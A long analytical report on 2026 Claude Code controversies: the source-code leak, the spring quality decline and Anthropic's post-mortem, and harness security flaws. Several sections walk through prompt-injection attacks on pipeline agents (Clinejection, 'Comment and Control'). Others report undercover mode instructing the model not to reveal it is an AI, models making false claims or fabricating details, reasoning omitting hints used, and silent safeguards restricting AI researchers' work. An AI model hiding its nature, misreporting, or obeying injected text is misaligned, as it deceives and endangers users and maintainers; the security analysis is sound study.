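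The list suggests that Anthropic took this danger seriously, but it also shows a weakness of judging commands by their text, which is that each new way of disguising a command may need another check. A sandbox avoids this problem because its limits don't depend on how a command is worded.

Crosley also found that the code enforces limits Anthropic had already published for auto mode. In this mode, the classifier checks whether an action matches what the user asked for. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the harness goes back to asking the user.

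Other parts of Claude Code depend on the model following instructions. In one mode, one agent coordinates several others, and Kim found that only a prompt defines how it does this. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not rubber-stamp weak work". Anthropic can easily change such a prompt, but nothing forces the model to obey it, just as nothing forces it to obey a line in a rules file.

Claude Code handles memory similarly. According to VentureBeat, the model has instructions to treat its notes from earlier sessions as hints and check them against the project's code. This should help with outdated notes, but it offers less protection against notes planted by an attacker, who may also have written the code the model checks them against.

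A comment in the code, dated March 10, 2026 and quoted by Kim, describes a bug in compaction, the summarising of long conversations. When compaction failed, the harness kept trying. According to the comment, 1,279 sessions had at least 50 consecutive failures, including one with 3,272, and the bug wasted an estimated 250,000 calls to Anthropic's servers per day. If the two counts cover the same day, the average was about 195 wasted calls per session. Anthropic fixed this by making the harness stop after three failures.

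Kim also found a function of 3,167 lines, with 12 levels of nesting, in a file of 5,594 lines. Programmers normally split up a function well before it reaches this length, because long functions are hard to test or review. Kim remarks that the function is poor publicity for the idea that AI will replace programmers. People also write functions like this, so it isn't clear that Claude is to blame, even given Cherny's statement about who writes the code. The function's length doesn't indicate how often it fails, but the compaction bug is better evidence of a quality problem, because Anthropic's own staff had measured its effects.

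VentureBeat reported that comments in the leaked code gave a "false claims rate" of 29–30% for version 8 of a model codenamed Capybara, up from 16.7% for version 4. The article doesn't explain what counted as a false claim or how Anthropic measured the rate. It also calls Capybara a variant of Claude 4.6, whereas Nolan, citing a draft announcement from Anthropic, identifies it as Mythos, which was unreleased at the time. Because both the test and the model are uncertain, these figures are not a reliable measure of how truthful Claude Code was for its customers.

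Readers also found unreleased features that Anthropic had hidden behind feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. The most discussed was KAIROS, an agent that would keep working in the background while the user was away. Kim thinks revealing such plans to competitors harmed Anthropic more than leaking the code, which it can rewrite. Axios reports that dozens of the hidden features appeared fully built, but Kim could not tell how close KAIROS was to being finished.

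### Decoy tools

Competitors can train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. To copy a coding agent, they could record the traffic between the harness and the model and train on the tool calls. Kim found that Claude Code has a feature flag to discourage this. When the flag is on, the harness adds a request for "fake tools" to the messages it sends to Anthropic's server. Kim concludes that the server then inserts false tool definitions into the system prompt to mislead competitors who record the traffic.

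The leaked code runs on the user's computer and only makes the request. It doesn't show whether the server acts on the request, what the false definitions contain or where they go. The server probably doesn't simply add them to the agent's working tools, because the model might then try to use one and get an error. Anthropic can also switch the feature on and off remotely, so the code doesn't show how many sessions the feature affected.

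Some reports claimed more than the code supports. Trend Micro presents it as established fact that the product's protections "inject fake tool definitions" and apply cryptographic signatures. The signatures belong to a second mechanism, which replaces some of the model's text with a signed summary. Kim found that this mechanism was active only for Anthropic's own staff.

On a charitable reading, Anthropic was protecting an expensive product from copying. Such decoys target the copyist, whereas a tool-poisoning attacker tries to turn an agent against its user. On a less charitable reading, Anthropic was using technical tricks to keep competitors out. Kim recounts that ten days before the leak, the company had used legal threats to make OpenCode, a rival harness, remove its built-in login for Claude subscribers. The leaked code also contains a mechanism for proving to the server that the program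 connecting to it is the genuine Claude Code.

Customers may ask whether Anthropic would, without telling them, put false text into the context of an agent they pay for. Such decoys could make the model choose worse tools or use up space that the task needs. Nothing in the client code shows that this happened, but users cannot rule it out because they cannot see the server's code or the full system prompt.

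### Undercover mode

Each commit to a project includes a short message, which anyone can read if the project is public. When Claude Code works outside Anthropic's own repositories, a file of about 90 lines can instruct it to leave certain things out of these messages. According to Kim, these include model codenames, the names of internal Slack channels and the phrase "Claude Code". InfoQ adds that the model must not mention that it is an AI. Users can force this "undercover mode" on but not off. According to a comment in the code, the mode guards against leaks of model codenames.

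Kim found that Anthropic's build process removes undercover mode from the versions that customers receive, which would mean that only Anthropic's staff could use it. Trend Micro also describes it as limited to staff. VentureBeat, however, suggested that it gave any organisation a technical framework for using agents in public without disclosing that use. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* described it as making code in public repositories look entirely human-written, and did not mention any limit on who had it.

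The version that customers receive does the opposite. It adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to each commit unless the user turns this off. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected almost 7.8 million commits with this line, by about 185,500 authors, from the tool's first 13 months.

Even so, open-source maintainers had reason to object. Before accepting a stranger's change, they may want to check it more carefully if a model wrote it and nobody has read it closely. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects and found that 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, 46.6% give no guidance, and 4.6% explicitly do not require disclosure. The Python project, for example, appreciates disclosure but leaves it to the contributor. An Anthropic employee in undercover mode could therefore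 break one project's rules while complying with another's. The leaked code doesn't record where employees used the mode, so it can't show whether anyone broke such a rule.

The instruction also has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic's staff work with unreleased models, and the usual co-author line includes the model's name, so leaving it in could reveal the name of an unreleased model. But this only partly justifies the instruction, because Anthropic could have kept the word "Claude" and removed the rest. Scientific American quotes Kim as accepting the need to hide codenames but objecting to "the AI actively pretend[ing] to be human". Anthropic did not reply to the magazine's request for comment.

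Undisclosed AI contributions are probably common with or without this feature. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked for disclosures of AI use in eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which ask for them. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 had one. The study treats this figure as a lower bound on actual AI use. A single person can also distort such counts. In one project, one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

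### The pattern that flags swearing

Claude Code checks the user's messages for swear words, insults and phrases such as "this sucks" using a regular expression, a decades-old method of searching for patterns in text. Developers found it funny that a company famous for its language models would detect emotions so crudely. Kim defended the choice as faster and cheaper than using a model.

The method is imprecise. The list includes "horrible", so a user who calmly asks Claude Code to tidy up a horrible function would count as frustrated. Scientific American reports that the code "appears to" log such messages as negative, which is more cautious than the magazine's headline. Kim told the magazine that the result does not change the model's answers and is only a "product health metric", a way to see whether a new release annoys people more than the last one.

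A programmer can check the first part of Kim's explanation in the code. The second part is an inference about what Anthropic does with the data after it leaves the user's computer. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, is more concerned about that stage. She told Scientific American that how a company uses such information is "a separate governance question", however simple the method of collecting it. A signal that a company collects for one purpose can end up in other parts of its product without users expecting or agreeing to it. Bogen compares this with older internet platforms, which used small behavioural cues to categorise people and decide what to show them.

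Software companies routinely count crashes and abandoned sessions, and a count of angry messages could serve the same purpose. Anthropic already receives the full text of each message, since the model has to process it, but the pattern adds a label that is easy to store and to combine with other records about the same person. The label does little harm if Anthropic only calculates an average for each release, but Bogen's concern applies if it keeps the labels for individual users. Outsiders can't tell from the leaked code which it does.

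### Open harnesses and an unnamed base model

Some developers played down the Claude Code leak because OpenAI and Google had deliberately released the code of their own harnesses, Codex and Gemini CLI. Kim replied that these companies had published only a toolkit, not the full workings of their main product. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that distinction. It compares the source code of eleven harnesses and treats the published versions of Codex and Gemini CLI as flagship products on a level with Claude Code, for which it had to use a leaked copy.

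Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues compared, Claude Code had the most tools, with 43. They considered Codex's safety design the most elaborate because it combines policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and sandboxes for three operating systems. OpenAI had published these defences, so secrecy is evidently not essential to a harness's security.

The study also casts doubt on the claim that the leak gave competitors an invaluable blueprint. The smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, yet its scores on the SWE-bench Verified test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the developers reported their own scores and used different models. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the additional code in commercial products mainly provides safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extensions.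 These features matter to customers, but competitors could already study them in Codex.

An open harness doesn't show what happens on the vendor's servers, and it may not reveal where the model came from. Earlier in March 2026, Cursor launched a new coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning in its launch post that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

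A developer named Fynn noticed a reference to Kimi in a response from Cursor's servers, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on March 20, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting service, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. The complaint was that Cursor had not told its customers.

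Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, responded that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). This indicates how much Cursor invested, but it doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi, because training on top of a good model can take a lot of computing power and still depend on what that model had already learned.

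Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, acknowledged that the company should have named Kimi at launch and promised to be clearer about future models. Cursor kept using the same base model. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reported that Composer 2.5, released on May 18, was built on Kimi K2.5, with 85% of the computing power now going into Cursor's own training.

The Composer 2 case is clearer than the disputes over Claude Code. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi and admitted that it had not disclosed this, whereas critics of the decoy tools and the swearing pattern still had to guess what Anthropic's servers did. The omission also had practical consequences for customers, since some companies restrict which suppliers' models their staff may use. But according to Moonshot, Fireworks ran the model for Cursor, so the use of Kimi is no evidence that customers' code went to Moonshot.

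### Did these disclosures change developers' trust?

Developers were losing trust in AI well before March 2026. In a large annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of respondents who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025). Stack Overflow (2025) announced that trust had reached an all-time low. Only 3% of the 2025 respondents said they highly trusted AI output, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

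Stack Overflow changed the possible answers to its question about trust in AI's output before the next survey, which seemed to show a recovery. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) states that more than 87% of respondents had some trust, up from 31% a year earlier. In 2026, respondents chose from the following options.

| Trust in AI output at work, 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| When the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
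| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. It includes everyone who trusts AI only when they can easily check the result, and some of them might well have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy. The 2025 figure for trust is also uncertain, because ADTmag reports it as both 33% and 29%, depending on which Stack Overflow publication it cites. The two surveys therefore can't show that trust nearly tripled, or even that it rose.

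Other answers in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) give no sign that the leak drove developers away from Claude Code. Claude Code was the most popular coding agent, at 66%, ahead of GitHub Copilot at 59%. Slightly more respondents wanted to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's, and 62% had a favourable view of AI tools, up from 60% in 2025. But popularity is a poor measure of trust, since an employer may choose the tool, and people may keep using a product they have doubts about because it works.

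The survey respondents are also self-selected. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that in 2026 it stopped asking whether they were professional developers. A small year-to-year change may reflect only a difference in who answered.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of the Claude Code leak or the Composer 2 disclosure. To do so, researchers would need to ask the same developers the same questions before and after, or compare developers who had heard the news with those who had not. They would also need to separate the leak's effect from that of other events that spring, when many users were already complaining that Claude Code's work had got worse.

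## February to April 2026: the decline in Claude Code's output

Most people who complained about Claude Code in early 2026 offered only impressions and single examples. Such complaints are hard to judge because people also start to notice a tool's faults as they get used to it, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) pointed out. But one team had kept its logs and published figures from them. Three weeks later, Anthropic admitted to three mistakes that had made Claude Code worse, though all three came after the decline in the team's logs had begun.

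### What one team found in its logs

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. On April 2, a GitHub account named StellarAccident posted an analysis of such records as an issue on Claude Code's repository, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Reporters tied the account to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, because she had linked to it on LinkedIn, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. She may not have done the analysis herself, since a commenter called noxa said he had written the report, in the Hacker News thread where Boris Cherny replied as bcherny. Noxa linked to a script under the GitHub account benvanik, which also holds the report's full text.

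*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. They contain 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, in which the model reasons before it acts. The work was mostly low-level programming, such as drivers for graphics chips.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
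| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily damage the surrounding code. Claude repeatedly inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it. It also used abbreviated variable names, which the team's rules file of more than 5,000 words prohibited.

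### Estimating hidden thinking

In early March, the text of the model's thinking began to disappear from the logs. It was missing from 1.5% of thinking blocks on March 5, 58% on March 8 and all of them from March 12 onward. Each block still had a signature, a long string of characters that accompanies the thinking in the model's response, as an example in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* shows.

In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and text, the signature's length closely tracked the text's length, with a correlation of 0.971 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The team could therefore estimate the length of a hidden passage from the length of its signature.

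| Period | Estimated median thinking per block | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 30–Feb 8 | 2,200 characters | |
| Late February | 720 characters | −67% |
| March 1–5 | 560 characters | −75% |
| From March 12 | 600 characters | −73% |

The method is sensible, but it assumes that Anthropic did not change the signatures when it hid the text. According to Cherny, the text users had been seeing was only a summary, so its length is an indirect measure of how much the model thought. The 67% fall is the most reliable of these figures because in late February every block still contained the text, so the team could check the estimate against it.

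The Laurenzo report's own estimates seem to contradict its opening claim that the hiding of Claude's thinking "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. The thinking was already two thirds shorter before Anthropic hid any of it, and it was slightly longer once all of it was hidden than in the first days of March.

### The limits of one team's data

The good period contains few edits to compare against. The percentages imply about 1,160 in those two weeks, compared with almost 15,000 between March 8 and 23. The team's work also changed, which may have changed how much reading it needed. In February the team ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in early March it moved to between five and ten or more at a time across ten projects.

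Some of the most striking figures are unreliable. The team built a hook that stopped Claude from ending a task early or blaming a fault on someone else's code. The hook fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the team wrote it in response to the decline, so the earlier zero is little evidence of a change. The report also gives an 80-fold rise in requests to Anthropic's servers, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. It counts 5,608 user prompts in February, though, and a prompt normally needs at least one request. The February request count must therefore be incomplete, which also undermines the report's estimates of how much computing the decline wasted.

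Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report, including its explanations of why less thinking leads to worse code. The report ends with a first-person plea to restore Claude's ability to think, which the model generated without any way to observe its own thinking budget. The counts of tool calls are better evidence because anyone with the logs could repeat them. But only the team has these logs, and many other users could not have done the same analysis on their own logs because Claude Code deletes old ones by default. SyFI's *TraceLab* now provides a broader collection of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 52 users.

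### Cherny's reply

Cherny disputed the team's main conclusion. He wrote that hiding the thinking changed only what users saw, not how much the model thought. It made responses faster because Anthropic no longer had to prepare summaries, and users could turn the summaries back on. He suggested that Claude had misread the logs because it found no thinking in them. That doesn't explain why the estimate from signatures fell before the text disappeared.

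Cherny offered two other changes as explanations for the fall in February. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets its own thinking time instead of working to a fixed budget. On March 3, medium reasoning effort became the default for Opus 4.6 (Anthropic later gave the date as March 4). Only the first change came early enough that it could explain the February fall.

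Users disagreed about whether Anthropic had told them of the new default. Cherny wrote that a dialog had announced it and let people opt out. The release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, also announced it, for subscribers on the Max and Team plans. But one commenter in the thread had learned of it only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and had lost about a day's work. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) adds that Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop application or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could not change the setting.

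noxa replied that he had seen the decline with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. If he had used those settings throughout, neither of Cherny's changes would explain his results. He accused Anthropic of cutting subscribers' thinking when its servers were busy and then hiding the evidence. His own figures give this little support. After the thinking was hidden, the estimated median was 18% lower outside US working hours than during them, the opposite of what users who blamed daytime load had expected. The report still infers rationing from the large swings between hours, but one of the highest values rests on only 13 blocks.

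A few hours after his first reply, Cherny described a more serious problem. He had read the transcripts of five sessions submitted by a user. All of them had run at high effort, so the new default had not caused the errors. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns, and he recommended turning it off while Anthropic investigated. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon posted more failures. Others asked why the GitHub issue was still closed.

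### The post-mortem of April 23

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the harness and related products. Anthropic says its API, through which other programs use the models, was unaffected.

| Change | Introduced | Removed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
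| Bug that kept deleting earlier thinking | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change, making medium effort the default, was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster and used less of each customer's allowance. Anthropic now calls the change the wrong choice. It tried to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium.

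The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its closing message, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, released the same day, tended to be wordy. When engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name the test or give a margin of error. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports this as a general 3% loss of quality, which one test can't establish.

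Users had no easy way to learn of this instruction. The April 16 entries in Anthropic's *Changelog* list dozens of changes, some as minor as the names of plan files, but not the limit on answer length. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a Reddit user found that instructions to be brief remained after April 20. The phrases the user quoted differ from the line Anthropic removed, so they don't show that the company failed to remove it.

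### How the caching bug worked

Each prompt normally begins with the entire previous one, so Anthropic's servers can cache the part they have already processed and reuse it with little computation. They delete the cached copy after a period of inactivity and then have to process the entire conversation again when the next message arrives. Cherny described an extreme case in which reprocessing a conversation of 900,000 tokens used up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

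Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to return to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was meant to delete the older thinking once, before the conversation was processed again, and then keep everything as usual. Because of the bug, it repeated the deletion with every later request and kept only the latest block of thinking.

Suppose the developer at the online shop sends five messages and takes a long lunch after the second. For simplicity, the model thinks once per message.

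| Message | Earlier thinking kept, as designed | Earlier thinking kept, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Fix the failing tests" | None yet | None yet |
| 2. "Do the same for gift cards" | 1 | 1 |
| *Lunch, 90 minutes* | | |
| 3. "Add discount codes" | 2 | 2 |
| 4. "Write a test for that" | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 5. "Tidy up the rounding code" | 2, 3 and 4 | 4 |

While working on message 3, the model reasons that the shop must subtract the discount before rounding the price, or some refunds will be a penny off. It writes the code in that order. By message 5, the code is still in the context, but the reasoning behind that order is gone. The order now looks arbitrary, and the model may reverse it while tidying up. To the developer, the agent seems to have forgotten a decision it made ten minutes earlier.

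If a developer typed a correction while the model was working on a task, the harness treated it as a new turn and deleted the thinking behind that task too. The repeated deletions also changed the earlier part of the prompt, so it no longer matched the stored copy. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

### Why Anthropic missed it

The caching change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only when someone resumed a session after leaving it for an hour, so a test that started a fresh session would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic and affected how messages queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed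 it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic calls such resumed sessions a corner case, but for some customers they are routine. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reported that he had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the related repositories, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is mildly encouraging for AI code review, although Anthropic already knew which change to examine.

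Anthropic missed the problem with the instruction on length because its tests, though run for several weeks, were too narrow. The company now promises to run broad tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, to introduce risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, who welcomed the post-mortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

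### What the post-mortem leaves open

The post-mortem confirms that the complaints of March and April had real causes, but it doesn't mention a decline in February. The symptoms in the Laurenzo report "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, as InfoQ writes, but the dates don't match.

| Week starting | Files read per edit | What changed in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
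| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default |
| March 9 | 2.2 | Thinking fully hidden |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Caching bug introduced |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Most of the decline came before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The change to medium effort could explain some of the further decline in March, if the team used the default setting. The caching bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the limit on answer length was introduced after the logs ended.

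Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. It became the default the day after the team's baseline period for thinking ended, and Cherny suspected it in individual sessions. The post-mortem never mentions it, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic ruled it out, fixed it or was still investigating. Opus 4.6, released the same month, is another possible cause, and the Laurenzo report doesn't separate its results by model. The sharpest fall in the table, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before adaptive thinking and within the period that the team considered good, so the ratio evidently also depends on the task.

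The post-mortem also does not give the number of customers who had worse results. That number matters most for the caching bug, because Anthropic writes that the display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The post-mortem also omits an issue raised on Reddit, where, according to InfoQ, users said that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and shows this only in its detailed logs.

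Some commenters on Hacker News reported the same decline when they used Claude through GitHub Copilot or another harness. If they were right, Claude Code's harness could not be the only cause. But they gave no measurements, and Anthropic says the API was unaffected. A good test would be to give the same tasks to the same model through both Claude Code and the API. Another commenter asked noxa for such a comparison, but the Laurenzo report doesn't contain one.

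Other figures from that spring don't settle the question either. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. Older Claude models had scored 51% and 50%, so the result doesn't indicate a decline. OpenAI's models did much better, at around 30%. Dave Kennedy, who heads the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but nobody else can check that figure without the data or the method.

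Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. It had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours, and it told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. But it denied that this was why it had lowered the default, citing slow responses and heavy token use instead. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives, because a model that thinks less answers sooner and costs less to run.

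Hidden thinking makes all these questions harder to answer. Several commenters suspected that Anthropic hid it to stop competitors from training on it, which was also the reason for the decoy tools in the leaked source code. Full access would not have settled everything, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In Anthropic research quoted by one commenter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in only 25% of cases. But with access, users could see when an agent was heading the wrong way and stop it, and could compare the length of its thinking from week to week. The Laurenzo report asks Anthropic to include the number of thinking tokens in each response. Customers could then see at once when the model began to think less, without any reasoning being revealed to competitors, though they would still have to trust Anthropic's count.

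### Earlier and later cases

Users had made similar complaints before. In late 2023, according to The Decoder, many accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied any significant change. In August 2025 users complained about Claude, and they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three faults on the company's servers. The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

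Anthropic's tests had missed these faults too, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve customers. Those checks were aimed at server faults, but the 2026 changes were in the harness. Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first.

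In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. But Anthropic had deliberately lowered the model's default effort, knowing that results would be slightly worse, so the second statement is true only if that setting doesn't count as part of the model. Customers pay for the model and the harness together and can't tell which has changed.

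Since then, Anthropic has announced some comparable changes more openly. *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026) states that Opus 4.8 uses high effort by default. Later entries in Anthropic's *Changelog* show that the company again shortens idle conversations to reduce processing. From October 30, Claude Code's extension for VS Code could replace a long conversation with a summary once the stored copy had expired. On November 4, Anthropic withdrew a fix that had preserved earlier thinking in some resumed sessions, and noted that this thinking "can now be dropped". Both changes appear in release notes that often list dozens of items a day.

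In June 2026, however, Anthropic deliberately limited a model without telling the people affected. Safeguards in its new Fable 5 reduced what the model would do for AI researchers and developers, some of whom accused the company of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic soon backed down. An update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) records that the safeguards were no longer silent by June 11.

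Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which also made it difficult for outsiders to measure Fable 5. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% of those sent to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much customers lost when they got the older model.

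## 2026: flaws in approval prompts, sandboxes and automated pipelines

The three mistakes that Anthropic admitted to in April 2026 were all in the harness, the software around the model, which security researchers were also increasingly studying. In 2025 they had mostly asked whether a model would follow instructions in a stranger's text. In 2026 they often assumed it would and examined what the harness did next. Some of the new attacks did not involve the model at all. The security company Manifold wrote about one group of flaws that "the vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new," according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

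### Agents that work unattended

A build pipeline tests, packages and publishes software automatically. GitHub's service for this, GitHub Actions, usually starts a temporary machine for each job and gives it the keys the job needs. Some projects also run a coding agent in these jobs, for example to sort new bug reports or review proposed changes.

Suppose the online shop makes its code public and sets up an agent to label each new issue. Any stranger can then start the agent by opening an issue, and nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. The stranger also writes much of what the agent reads. If that text misleads the model, the agent can use any key it can reach on the machine where it runs and post the result in a public comment. Microsoft, whose threat intelligence team studied such setups, points out that the job's configuration is also public, so an attacker can check in advance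 which tools the agent has.

Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs, added a job to its own repository on December 21, 2025 that ran Claude Code on every new issue, whoever had opened it, with access to the command line. Security researcher Adnan Khan describes the consequences in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The job's GitHub token could not change Cline's code, so the setup looked restricted. But the job shared temporary storage with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the Claude Code job could leave files for the nightly job to run, and the nightly job held publishing tokens that also worked for Cline's normal releases.

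Khan reported this on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried again three times over the next five weeks, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the team deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its publishing tokens, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens. When Khan passed on a message from someone who claimed to have working tokens, Cline assured him on February 11 that all the old ones were invalid. Six days later, someone used the token Cline had missed to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline replaced that version after about eight hours. Its extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors were not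 affected.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Downloads can overcount developer machines, since one developer can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Cline likewise wrote that it had delivered no malicious code, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the release as malicious. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that steals passwords, as the Nx attackers had done with theirs.

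How the attacker got the token is less certain. The article that LWN quotes states as fact that the attack began with a prompt injection in an issue title. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly job around the start of February, possibly using an attack tool he had published, but he calls the issue-sorting agent only the most obvious way in. Cline's post-mortem explains how the attack could have worked but doesn't show that it happened that way.

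Cline has since stopped storing npm tokens, as Nx did after its own compromise, and now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page. Its original mistake was to let a model use the command line in a pipeline that processes untrusted text, which Cline describes as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Three vendors' own pipeline agents

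Cline's maintainers had configured their agent badly, but in April the security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers showed that products from the big vendors could fail in a similar way. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that their attack, which they called "Comment and Control", worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

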